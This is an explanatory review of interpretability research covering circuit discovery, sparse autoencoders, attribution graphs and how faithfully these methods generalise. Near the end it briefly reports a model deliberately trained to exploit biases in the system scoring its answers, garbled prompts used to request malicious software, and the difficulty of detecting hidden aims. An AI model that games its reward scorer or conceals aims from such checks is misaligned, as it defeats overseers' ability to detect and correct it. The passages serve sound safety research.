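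To see what keys and queries contain, researchers often look only at the few directions that account for most of their variation, which they find with *singular value decomposition* (SVD). Friedman and colleagues computed these directions from 1,000 training sentences. They then kept only the first few directions in the second layer's keys and queries, and ran the rest of the model as before. The result is a *proxy model*, a simpler model that people study in place of the original.

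With only four directions, the proxy made the same prediction as the original on nearly 100% of the familiar structures. It agreed much less often on deeper nesting and on unfamiliar structures, although the original still handled the unfamiliar structures almost perfectly. A second kind of proxy, which replaced each key and query with the centre of a cluster of similar ones, also agreed with the original less often on the new sentences.

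Suppose, for example, that a key stores the depth as two numbers. The first is 1 for even depths and −1 for odd ones, and the second is a tenth of the depth. If the sample contains only depths 1 and 2, equally often, the first number accounts for over 99% of the variation and is enough to distinguish the two depths. But without the second number, depth 3 would be indistinguishable from depth 1, because both have the same first number.

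Friedman and colleagues found a similar pattern in the real models, where one of the main directions separates even depths from odd ones. Many of the original model's mistakes came from attending to brackets two levels too deep or too shallow. A proxy with eight directions reproduced these mistakes at moderate depths. But at depths 11 and 12, it did poorly in some cases that the original got right.

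Another simplification, *one-hot attention*, makes the model look better at deep nesting than it is, whereas the SVD proxy makes it look worse. Earlier studies had found that transformers trained on such brackets give almost all the attention in their last layer to the bracket that needs closing. One-hot attention gives all of it to the position with the highest score. This proxy matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. On deep sentences, the original sometimes gave the right bracket the highest score but still took too much information from the others. Attention weights are proportional to e^score, so a bracket that scores 5 points above every other position gets 94% of the attention if there are ten others, but only 71% if there are sixty.

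Friedman and colleagues think computing the SVD from a wider sample would help in some cases. It can't fix every failure, because one-hot attention doesn't use a sample. Even in a wide sample, a feature that matters only for rare inputs may account for little of the variation, so a method that ranks directions by variation would still drop it.

In their second experiment, they trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep, then tested them on more deeply nested Java functions and on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one attention head at a time (each layer has four, working in parallel) and compared the simplified model's predictions with the original's, using only the characters that the original predicted correctly. The predictions matched less often in the new languages than in Java. Deeper nesting made no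 visible difference, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

The drop was largest where the model has to pick out one earlier item exactly, as when it closes a bracket or repeats a variable name, and smaller for spaces and keywords. For repeated names, one head mattered far more than the rest. It seems to be an *induction head*, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came after it. When the researchers reduced this head's keys and queries to 16 directions, agreement on the characters in repeated names was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in a new language. A test on Java alone would have revealed that this simplification was poor even on familiar code. The four-direction bracket proxy is more worrying because it passed the test on familiar inputs almost perfectly.

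These models are small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one part of them at a time. They suspect that simplifying a whole circuit would cause larger errors. They also cite a precedent in neuroscience, where researchers long studied the retina with simple bars and grids. When researchers later used more natural images, they found cells that respond only when an object moves differently from its background, which the simpler stimuli could not have revealed.

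### One task, several circuits

The usual methods for discovering circuits in language models also depend on a sample, which is a dataset of prompts meant to represent a task such as addition. They estimate how much the answer depends on each connection for each prompt, average these estimates over the dataset, and keep the connections with the highest averages. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task also works on another.

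They measured this with a faithfulness score. A language model gives every possible next word a number called a logit, and m is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong answer. The score is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where G is the whole model, C is the model with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the model with nothing intact. To disable a component, the researchers give it the activation it has on an altered prompt. If m is 4 for the whole model, −2 with nothing intact and 3 for the circuit, then f = 5/6, or about 0.83. A circuit can score above 1 if it favours the right answer more strongly than the whole model does, and below 0 if it does worse than the model with nothing intact.

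Rai and colleagues studied four tasks in GPT-2 small and two newer models with seven or eight billion weights, though not every model could do every task. They wrote 32 variants of the tasks, which differed in sentence structure, complexity or subject matter. For each variant they found a circuit from 600 prompts, keeping the top 5% of connections, and tested it on 200 other prompts from each related variant. They counted a circuit as *transferring* if it did as well on a related variant as that variant's own circuit, allowing for noise.

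| Task | Pairs that transferred both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the right name ("John gave an apple to") | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recall which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Add numbers | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continue a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. One of the largest drops was in Qwen2.5-7B on the boxes task. A circuit found on questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object, although a person would call both the same task.

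The 86 one-way results don't show that the variants in each pair use unrelated mechanisms, because one variant may need everything that the other needs and more. In the model Llama-3.1-8B, for example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but a circuit for adding two didn't work for adding three. Some failures may also be mild, because a transfer counted as a failure whenever the shortfall was larger than noise would explain. The seven pairs that failed both ways are better evidence of separate mechanisms. Low overlap between two circuits' connections is weaker evidence, because circuits with little overlap can support the same task, according to a 2026 finding by Chen and colleagues that Rai and colleagues cite.

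A wider dataset improves a circuit's scores but can make it harder to interpret. When Rai and colleagues used an equal mix of addition prompts and prompts about boxes, the method found one circuit in Llama with faithfulness scores of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. About 98% of the mixed circuit's connections also appeared in at least one of the two separate circuits. The method had apparently merged two mechanisms, but the faithfulness scores did not show this.

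The proposed remedy, *data-driven circuit discovery*, scores the network's connections separately for each prompt, groups prompts with similar scores, and then finds one circuit per group. On mixtures of different tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task. The method also worked fairly well on the seven pairs of variants that had failed to transfer in either direction. In four pairs, different groups' circuits clearly covered different variants, and a fifth showed the same pattern more weakly. Grouping the prompts at random produced such a pattern in two of the seven pairs.

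For the other 129 pairs, however, the grouping was not consistently better than a random one, and the researchers had set the number of groups for each task themselves. They treat the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms. They also leave open how to assign a new prompt to a group, and without a rule for this, nobody can say which circuit is supposed to explain a new input.

### Circuits certified over a region

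Hadad and colleagues require a circuit's output to stay within a fixed tolerance of the network's output for every input in a continuous region, rather than only for a sample of inputs. To check this, they connect the network and the circuit to the same input and use a verifier of the kind described earlier to bound the difference between the two outputs.

The search for a circuit started with the whole network and removed one component at a time, as long as the remaining circuit still passed a test. In the ordinary version, the circuit had to match the network on three images. In the certified version, it also had to match on every image within a small distance of any of those three. A verifier checked how many of the ordinary circuits would have passed the stricter test.

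| Network's task | Components to choose from | Ordinary circuit: average size | Ordinary circuits that passed the stricter test | Certified circuit: average size | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify small photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Read digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Recognise traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
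| Guide an aircraft along a taxiway | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Certification was thousands of times slower than the ordinary search, which took less than a third of a second. But the certified circuits needed fewer than four extra components on average.

The pass rates are low partly because the test is strict. A circuit fails if even one input in the region breaks the tolerance, however rare such inputs are. The rates also depend on what the circuit must reproduce, which in these tests was the network's score for the right class. When Hadad and colleagues instead required the right class to keep at least half its lead over the runner-up, 73% of the ordinary digit circuits passed. Most of these circuits would therefore still give the right answer on slightly altered images, though their scores might differ noticeably from the network's.

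Each certificate also covers only three images and their close neighbours, so a new image needs a new proof. For digits, each pixel could change by at most 0.01. When the researchers raised the limit to 0.05, none of the ordinary circuits passed, and the certified ones kept almost 29 of the network's 31 units on average, too many to explain much.

A circuit's behaviour also depends on the values given to the components outside it. The tests above set those components to zero. In a separate experiment, Hadad and colleagues let them take any values that inputs in the region could produce. Circuits found with the outside components fixed at zero or at their average values passed this test in only 33% to 63% of cases.

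The networks have only about 10,000 to 270,000 weights. For the three that contain filters (small patterns that the network slides across an image), the search considered only the filters and left the later layers intact. The verifier still ran out of time on 1% to 5% of the ordinary circuits, and the reported percentages exclude those cases.

### Sparse autoencoders

These circuits all consist of units, filters or attention heads, but a single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers look for more meaningful parts with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that represents a layer's activations as a combination of a few *features* from a large dictionary. One public autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B has about 128,000 features, 32 times the number of activations it represents.

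If h is the list of activations for one input, the autoencoder computes

z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e), then ĥ = W_d z + b_d

Each number in z says how active one feature is. Each column of W_d is that feature's direction, usually with its length fixed at 1, and the columns together form the dictionary. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_k)

over activations recorded on a large collection of text. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction ĥ, and the second penalises activity, so that most features stay at zero. After training, people look at the inputs on which a feature is active and try to name what they have in common.

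Neither term measures whether the network itself uses these features. The penalty also makes the autoencoder always underestimate a feature's strength. If h is exactly 3 times one feature's direction, the loss is (3 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 3 − λ/2. To avoid this, some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the k most active features for each input. Researchers commonly set k between 32 and 150, according to the survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

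A more serious side effect is *feature absorption*. Suppose a network represents "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" by two perpendicular directions of length 1, and h for the word "short" is their sum. With one feature for each direction, both have an activity of 1 and the penalty is 2λ. A single merged feature pointing halfway between them needs an activity of only √2, so its penalty is about 1.41λ. Both versions reconstruct h perfectly, so training pushes toward the merged one. The "starts with S" feature is then inactive on "short" but works as expected on other words. Someone who checked it on a sample without "short" could easily conclude that it detects every word beginning with S.

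### Dictionaries on unfamiliar text

*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a dictionary trained on one kind of text is applied to another. Activations on any kind of text tend to concentrate along certain main directions, and a dictionary trained on that text will mostly cover those directions. Activations on other text may concentrate along different ones.

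In the simplest case, the dictionary covers one direction and all the activations on the new text lie along another, at an angle θ to the first. The dictionary then misses a fraction sin²θ of each activation's squared length, which is 25% at 30°. Lim and colleagues define a similar distance for many directions, the *faithfulness gap*, and prove that the extra error lies between two multiples of the gap's square. The proof concerns only the main directions. A real dictionary has many more features than the layer has dimensions, so it can usually represent the new activations, though perhaps with the wrong features.

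Their remedy keeps the part of the autoencoder that calculates z and changes only the dictionary. It rotates the dictionary towards the main directions of the new text's activations, then adjusts it to reconstruct those activations better. This needs about 2,000 recorded activations and took less than three seconds for the two smaller models in the study. To measure the effect, they replaced a layer's activations with the reconstruction and recorded the change in the model's prediction loss, which would ideally be zero.

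| Model | Newer web text: original → adapted dictionary | Financial filings | Prompts that induce false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.0185 → 0.0011 | 0.0089 → 0.0037 | 0.0406 → 0.0017 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.0216 → 0.0207 | 0.0170 → 0.0098 | 0.0252 → 0.0163 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | – | 0.0652 → 0.0602 |

Adapting the dictionary helped in every case and usually did at least as well as training a new autoencoder on the new text. But the original dictionaries hadn't failed badly. A change of 0.04 in the loss changes the probability of the right next token by about 4%. The improvement for the largest model was also small. The main comparisons are between methods on unfamiliar text, so they don't show how much of the original error came from the change of text.

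A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a good explanation. Lim and colleagues removed the 32 features that seemed most important for a prediction and measured how far the right answer's logit fell. A large fall suggests that the features mattered. They ran this test on GPT-2 with *transcoders*, which resemble autoencoders but predict part of a layer's output from its input. Rotating the dictionary without the second adjustment closed the faithfulness gap completely but lowered the score from 0.74 to 0.44. With both steps, the score rose to 0.96. Closing the gap, which the theory concentrates on, was therefore not enough.

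In one example, GPT-2 was about to predict the word "American", and Lim and colleagues calculated whether the three most important features favoured nationality words over other words. The features did not favour them with the original dictionary (a total of −0.55) but did with the adapted one (+1.39). Each feature was active to the same degree in both cases, and only the features' directions had changed. The example supports adaptation, but it also means that a name given to a feature on familiar text may not describe it accurately after the adaptation.

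### Dictionaries that change with the seed

Training an autoencoder twice, even on the same text, can produce two different dictionaries of features. Barez and colleagues, citing work by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, report that autoencoders trained from different random seeds often share fewer than half of their features. Méloux and colleagues similarly found many valid circuits in tiny networks, but here the variation comes from the autoencoder, since the language model stays the same.

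Features that are common and have a clear meaning tend to reappear across seeds, and broader groups of related features may be more consistent than individual ones. Variation between seeds is therefore less of a problem for someone who wants an overview of what a model represents than for someone looking for a rare behaviour, because rare features vary the most. It also makes it harder to show that one autoencoder design is better than another, since few comparisons check whether the designs differ by more than the seeds do.

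There is a theoretical reason to expect this instability. Suppose a layer's activations are sparse combinations of some true set of features. Classical results guarantee that one can recover this set, up to reordering and rescaling, if the features' directions are nearly perpendicular. The guarantee fails when many directions are similar. In the "short" example, the merged direction lies at 45° to each of the other two, so a dictionary containing all three can describe the same activation exactly in two different ways. Barez and colleagues think such overlap is probably unavoidable in large language models.

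Miller and colleagues (2026), whose work Barez and colleagues describe, change the language model itself. They train it further together with its autoencoder while pushing the dictionary's directions towards perpendicular. Each activation then has only one description, which researchers can recover reliably. This works for anyone willing to use the altered model, but it doesn't tell us which features the original model used. A layer with 1,000 dimensions also has room for only 1,000 exactly perpendicular directions, far fewer than a typical dictionary contains.

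### Comparison with a simple probe

Someone who already knows which concept they want to detect can train a *linear probe* instead of using a sparse autoencoder. A probe is a weighted sum of all the activations in a layer, fitted to labelled examples of the concept. In 2025 Google DeepMind's safety researchers published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and made research on them a lower priority. Lim and colleagues cite this work as evidence that autoencoder features do worse on tasks with unfamiliar data than dense methods, which use all the activations.

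Feature absorption is one possible reason. A probe for "starts with S" can respond to both directions in the "short" example, while the autoencoder's feature misses the word. Researchers detect absorption by looking for inputs where a probe responds strongly and the matching feature doesn't. Autoencoders that score better on the usual measures may not fix this. Barez and colleagues note that better reconstruction at a given level of sparsity hasn't reliably improved results on practical tasks.

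The best defence of autoencoders is that they can suggest concepts nobody had in mind, while a probe can find only what someone has thought to look for and labelled. Barez and colleagues recommend probes and other supervised methods for known concepts and autoencoders for exploration. That seems right, so we learn little about an autoencoder's value for discovery when it loses to a probe on a known concept.

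A feature found by exploration still needs testing before anyone relies on it. Barez and colleagues suggest checking whether removing the feature removes the concept from the model's answers, whether activating it alone produces the concept, and whether it affects anything else. These checks use only a sample of prompts, so a feature that passes on one kind of text may fail on another. Repeating them on autoencoders trained with different random seeds would help separate features of the model from accidents of training the autoencoder, although it multiplies the work.

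## What interpretability methods recover in large language models

The features active on a prompt show what a language model has represented, but not the steps it takes from a question to an answer. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic published a way to trace those steps for one prompt at a time. Others have since measured how much explanations of this kind depend on the choice of prompts, their wording and the analyst's settings.

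### Tracing one answer through a model

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) begins by building a *replacement model*. This model keeps the original's attention but replaces the ordinary units, which process each token separately, with up to 30 million transcoder features. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one.

On its own, the replacement only roughly matches the original model. For an 18-layer test model, the replacement's most likely next token was the same as the original's on only 50% of prompts. The test left out prompts on which the original was wrong or at least 80% confident, so the figure might be higher on ordinary text.

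For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore make a corrected version of the replacement model. They add the difference between the two models' activations as fixed error terms, and hold the attention weights and some scaling factors at the original's values. These changes guarantee that the corrected version gives exactly the same outputs as the original on that prompt. Even a replacement with no useful features would match, because the error terms would supply whatever activations it failed to reproduce.

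Once these quantities are fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions. If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 2 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 0.5, the "Texas" feature adds 1 to the "say Austin" feature's input. An *attribution graph* shows features, tokens and error terms as points and these contributions as arrows, leading from the prompt to the next token.

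The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows, so an algorithm keeps only the parts that most influence the answer. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the points and lowers the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20%. Researchers then name the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and check whether other features and the answer change as predicted. Some agreement with the predictions is automatic because the procedure holds activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so the effect on the model's answer is better evidence.

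### Capitals, rhymes and sums

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model outputs "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged.

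The researchers then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for an intermediate step, because a model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would not be expected to name California's capital. The graph also contained direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut as well.

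Another prompt asked for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of that line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a line ending in "habit" instead. Lindsey and colleagues found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the replacement model may have lacked features for the planned word.

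For the sum 36 + 59, one path in the graph computes the last digit and others estimate the size of the answer. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a last digit of 6, the model output 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. But when they suppressed the features for 9, it output 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 and 6.

The last-digit path includes features for particular pairs, such as "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9". Some intermediate step like this is necessary because one feature can't detect a sum directly from the two numbers. Before activation, a feature's total is one quantity that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second. The totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore add up to the same amount as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two totals both exceed the feature's threshold, at least one of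 the other two must too, so the feature responds to a sum of 4 or 6 as well as to 5.

Two-digit addition has few enough inputs to list, so the researchers could check their feature names against every input. Some names they had chosen by looking at ordinary text were wrong. For instance, they had mistaken a "6 plus 9" feature for one that detects any sum ending in 5. They expect such mistakes to be more common for vaguer concepts, such as kinds of refusal.

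These are also selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, the explanations covered only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

### Why a graph describes only one prompt

Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph doesn't show how the model determined which earlier words to attend to. When "Aunt" appears again in a text that has already mentioned "Aunt Sally", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it came just after "Aunt". Similarly, when the model selected 1945 from three options for the end of the Second World War, the graph linked its answer, "B", to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but didn't show how the model identified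 1945 as correct.

The attention weights and error terms change with the prompt, so the arrows can change too. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected replacement to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and can diverge from it further away. To test this, they made the same changes to the activations of both models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical), but they diverged considerably in later layers.

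Features can also be too specific to express a general rule. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. A "say *during*" feature in the graph for one prompt could therefore be absent from the graph for another.

One way around this is to read the connections between features from the replacement's weights, since part of each connection is the same for every prompt. But many features with strong connections are never active together, so those connections never affect an answer. Ameisen and colleagues filtered them out by giving more weight to features that are often active together. The filter made the results easier to interpret, but it handles suppression badly. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, and the filter discards a connection that matters.

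A simpler graph can also hide steps. In one version of the replacement, each feature wrote to only one layer. On a prompt about capitals, this version showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other over several layers. The usual version collapsed the repeated "Copenhagen" features into the first layer, so its graph omitted this interaction. If the features also interact this way in the original model, the simpler graph is wrong about the mechanism.

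*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention to the graphs. Features contribute to both the query and the key, so the match between them is a sum over pairs of features. In the "Aunt Sally" example, a useful explanation would pair "the current word is *Aunt*" with "the previous word was *Aunt*". With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs. This extension addresses the most serious omission, but the error terms and overly specific features are separate problems.

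### Testing every subset of twelve neurons

Researchers often support an explanation by changing a group of components and showing that the model's answer changes. In a 2026 essay, the company Goodfire described removing 18 neurons from the language model Qwen3-32B. The model then answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the probability of "Scar" at 0.91.

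In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asks how much of such a group is necessary. A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested all of them, in models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion weights.

The first experiment used ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong answers by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons also mattered on reworded and new questions. They looked like part of a mechanism for recalling capitals.

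But giving these neurons the values they had on other capital questions changed almost nothing. Their activations were typically about 2.5 in magnitude and varied by only about 0.12 between questions. The model relied on this nearly constant signal, yet Yavuz found no sign that it carried information about any particular capital. The usual control, comparing the group with random neurons, would not have revealed this.

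The second experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?" The first step gives Simba and the second gives Scar. Yavuz recorded the values of 12 selected neurons while the model answered the first step alone, then copied them into a run on the full question. The answer "flips" if this makes the model rank the first step's answer above the second's.

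| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Size of smallest subset that flips the answer | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Flipped questions with two non-overlapping subsets that each work | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Median fall in the margin, same question | 152% | 189% | 182% |
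| Median fall in the margin, other questions | 18% | 9% | 11% |

The full group was rarely necessary, and often two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer. The neurons' effects roughly add up, so whether two such subsets exist depends on the initial margin, and finding them doesn't show that the model has two complete mechanisms. Suppose eight neurons each lower the margin by 1. If the margin is 2.5, any three of them flip the answer, and the eight include two separate sets of three. If it is 4.5, a flip takes five neurons, and any two sets of five must overlap.

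The data fit this account. Non-overlapping subsets existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at some of the results, so this comparison is exploratory.

Part of the effect was general disruption. Even copying in values from an unrelated two-step question lowered the margin by 85% to 92%.

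This is a small study by a single author, with at most 11 questions per model and one random group for each question. It intervened only at the last token of the prompt, and it evaluated the non-overlapping subsets by their logits, without generating answers. The results are not evidence about Goodfire's 18 neurons in particular, but they show why a changed answer is weak evidence that a group is the whole mechanism or the only one.

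### When reasonable settings give different circuits

Mahale measured how much a circuit depends on the analyst's choices, using GPT-2 small and the task of choosing the right name to complete a sentence. The choices included how to score connections, how to disable them, and how to decide when a circuit is large enough, and every option came from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. With the rest, no circuit met the threshold set by that combination.

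A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement, like one a company might file with a regulator, of which part of the model was responsible and how widely the circuit spread. The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs of circuits. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers (41.1% of circuits), and the second most common attributed it to late layers (28.5%). The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections, compared with about 0.3% for random circuits of typical size.

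The 73.2% figure exaggerates the disagreement about where the behaviour is located, because the settings also determine a circuit's size, and the statements depend on size. Among circuits with the same number of connections, statements differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 42% for random circuits, so the circuits do contain information about the model. But very large circuits, which all produced the same statement, lower the 27% average. At each size of 2,000 connections or fewer, statements differed in 34% to 58% of pairs.

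The choice between different circuits would matter less if they did the same job, so Mahale compared which examples each circuit got right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of examples, barely more than chance would produce given how often each circuit was right (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 means chance agreement).

Agreeing on one setting would not remove the disagreement. Standardising the measure of a circuit's quality, the most influential choice, reduced it only from 73.2% to 59.4%. The study also has a single author and covers one small model and one task, and more than half of the surviving circuits came from one of the four quality measures.

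### New samples and new wordings

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) separates three kinds of variation within the same task. The circuit found can change with a new sample of similar prompts or when the prompts are reworded, and a circuit that is faithful on average can score very poorly on a single prompt.

They trace part of the first kind to the standard way of scoring connections, which multiplies the total change in an activation by the average slope of the output with respect to that activation. Suppose the output is y² + 0.9z, where y is the square of the input and z equals the input. As the input moves steadily from 0 to 1, the first term changes the output by 1 and the second changes it by 0.9. The standard method scores them about 0.67 and 0.9, which puts them in the wrong order. Wu and colleagues instead multiply each small change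 in the activation by the slope at that moment and add up the results, which gives 1 and 0.9.

The comparison used four sets of 1,000 prompts drawn from about 10,000, and a circuit was found for each set. Circuits found using the new scores overlapped across sets at least as much as those found using the standard scores, and often more.

Even with better scoring, the circuits depended on wording. When GPT-2 small had to choose between singular and plural verbs, the circuits for individual prompts formed two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. This agrees with Rai and colleagues' finding that circuits often fail on other versions of a task.

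Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because nobody can try every possible wording. This is a good reason for caution when steering a model with a circuit found on a few templates. But the number of circuits may still be limited, because different wordings can share one. In this example, several templates shared each of the two circuits.

Most of the very poor scores on single prompts are not a serious concern. The score measures how far a circuit's faithfulness, its effect divided by the full model's effect, is from 1. If the full model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the score is 20, even though the two effects differ by only 0.2. Wu and colleagues found that the worst scores usually came from prompts where the full model's effect was close to zero.

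### Models trained to be sparse

Researchers can train a model that should be easier to interpret, instead of trying to explain an ordinary one. In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which most weights are zero, and found that these models use smaller circuits for a task than ordinary models do. Wu and colleagues used two code-completion tasks to test whether such models also use the same circuit when a task is worded differently.

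The sparse models still used different circuits for different templates. These circuits overlapped more as the number of non-zero weights fell, but so did circuits for different tasks, and for one of the two tasks the overlap between its templates was no greater than the overlap between tasks. The increase therefore may not mean that the models were merging the templates' circuits. Some increase is likely because fewer connections are available. For example, two random sets of 100 connections share 10 on average when drawn from 1,000, but 50 when drawn from 200.

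Making a network sparse so that it is easier to read also limits what it can learn at a given size. A dense network of the same size can compute every mapping that the sparse one can, as well as some that it can't. A sparse model therefore has to be larger to learn the same range of mappings.

### Why finding nothing proves little

One successful intervention is enough to show that a component affects an answer, but it is harder to show that the component is *the* mechanism. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues) gives the example of changing some activations so that a model refuses a request. The result supports the claim that these activations affect refusal under the conditions tested, but it doesn't rule out other mechanisms or show that the effect will hold for new kinds of request.

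In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions needed to single out one mechanism. Activation patching, for example, assumes that the patch doesn't activate a parallel circuit that is normally dormant. Lin and Liu picked the ten papers deliberately, so the result doesn't show how common the omission is.

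A claim that a mechanism is absent requires still more evidence, because it covers every component and every relevant input. If removing a component doesn't change the answer, the model may still use that component when it is present, since other components can take over when it is removed. Yavuz cites earlier studies that found such backups in language models.

Attribution graphs can also omit inactive features that help explain an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. This suppression helps explain why the model answers questions about Michael Jordan, but a graph of the active features omits the suppressed ones. Researchers found the suppressed features by comparing such questions with ones about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

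The graphs can also fail to explain responses to unusual prompts. When someone used deliberately garbled text to ask the model for malicious software, almost all the points above the garbled words were error terms, so the graph could not show why the model refused. This matters for safety because people who want to misuse a model have a reason to write unusual prompts.

Failing to find a hidden aim in a model may be only weak evidence that it has none. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and that a method detects such an aim in 25% of the models that have one, with no false alarms. If the method finds nothing, the chance falls only to 7.7%. With a method that detected 99% of hidden aims, the same result would lower the chance to about 0.1%. These numbers are invented, because nobody knows the detection rate for aims that arise in ordinary training.

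Lindsey and colleagues likewise say that a failure to find problems with their method should only modestly reduce suspicion. The method did succeed on a model that colleagues had trained to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers, though the researchers already knew about this hidden aim. Features for those biases were active in every conversation with the model, including ones in which the biases were irrelevant.

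### Complete explanations or useful ones

Researchers disagree about how complete an explanation needs to be. Barez and colleagues distinguish six approaches in their survey, including an "ambitious" one that aims for complete mechanistic understanding and a "pragmatic" one in which researchers develop safety measures and judge them by their results on test tasks.

Ameisen and colleagues describe an ambitious goal of "globally interpretable units connected by interpretable edges which are globally valid", meaning that the parts and connections should keep their meaning on every input. They acknowledge that their graphs fall short of this. The argument for this goal is that training may produce mechanisms nobody anticipates, and Lindsey and colleagues expect these to become harder to guess as models become more capable. Lindsey and colleagues also say that the present gaps are far too large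 for anyone to guarantee that a powerful model is safe.

Supporters of pragmatic interpretability want researchers to improve their methods against measurable proxies for the real goal, instead of "using model internals to understand or explain behaviour" (quoted by Joshi and colleagues). This standard doesn't require a unique circuit. If a probe reliably detects harmful requests, an operator can use it without knowing how the model represents harm. Google DeepMind's shift away from sparse autoencoders fits this view.

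Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a test task doesn't show when an interpretability method will keep working. A probe can detect a concept accurately even when strengthening the direction it found doesn't control the model's behaviour, and removing a circuit can suppress a behaviour on test prompts but not on new ones. They want researchers to state exactly what they measured and which alternative explanations remain.

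The pragmatic standard seems right for a monitor that looks for a known kind of request, because developers can keep testing it on new examples. The standard is much harder to apply to methods that search for hidden aims. Researchers can plant an aim in a model and check whether a method finds it, but an aim that arose in ordinary training might be harder to detect. Nobody has a collection of models with such aims to test on.
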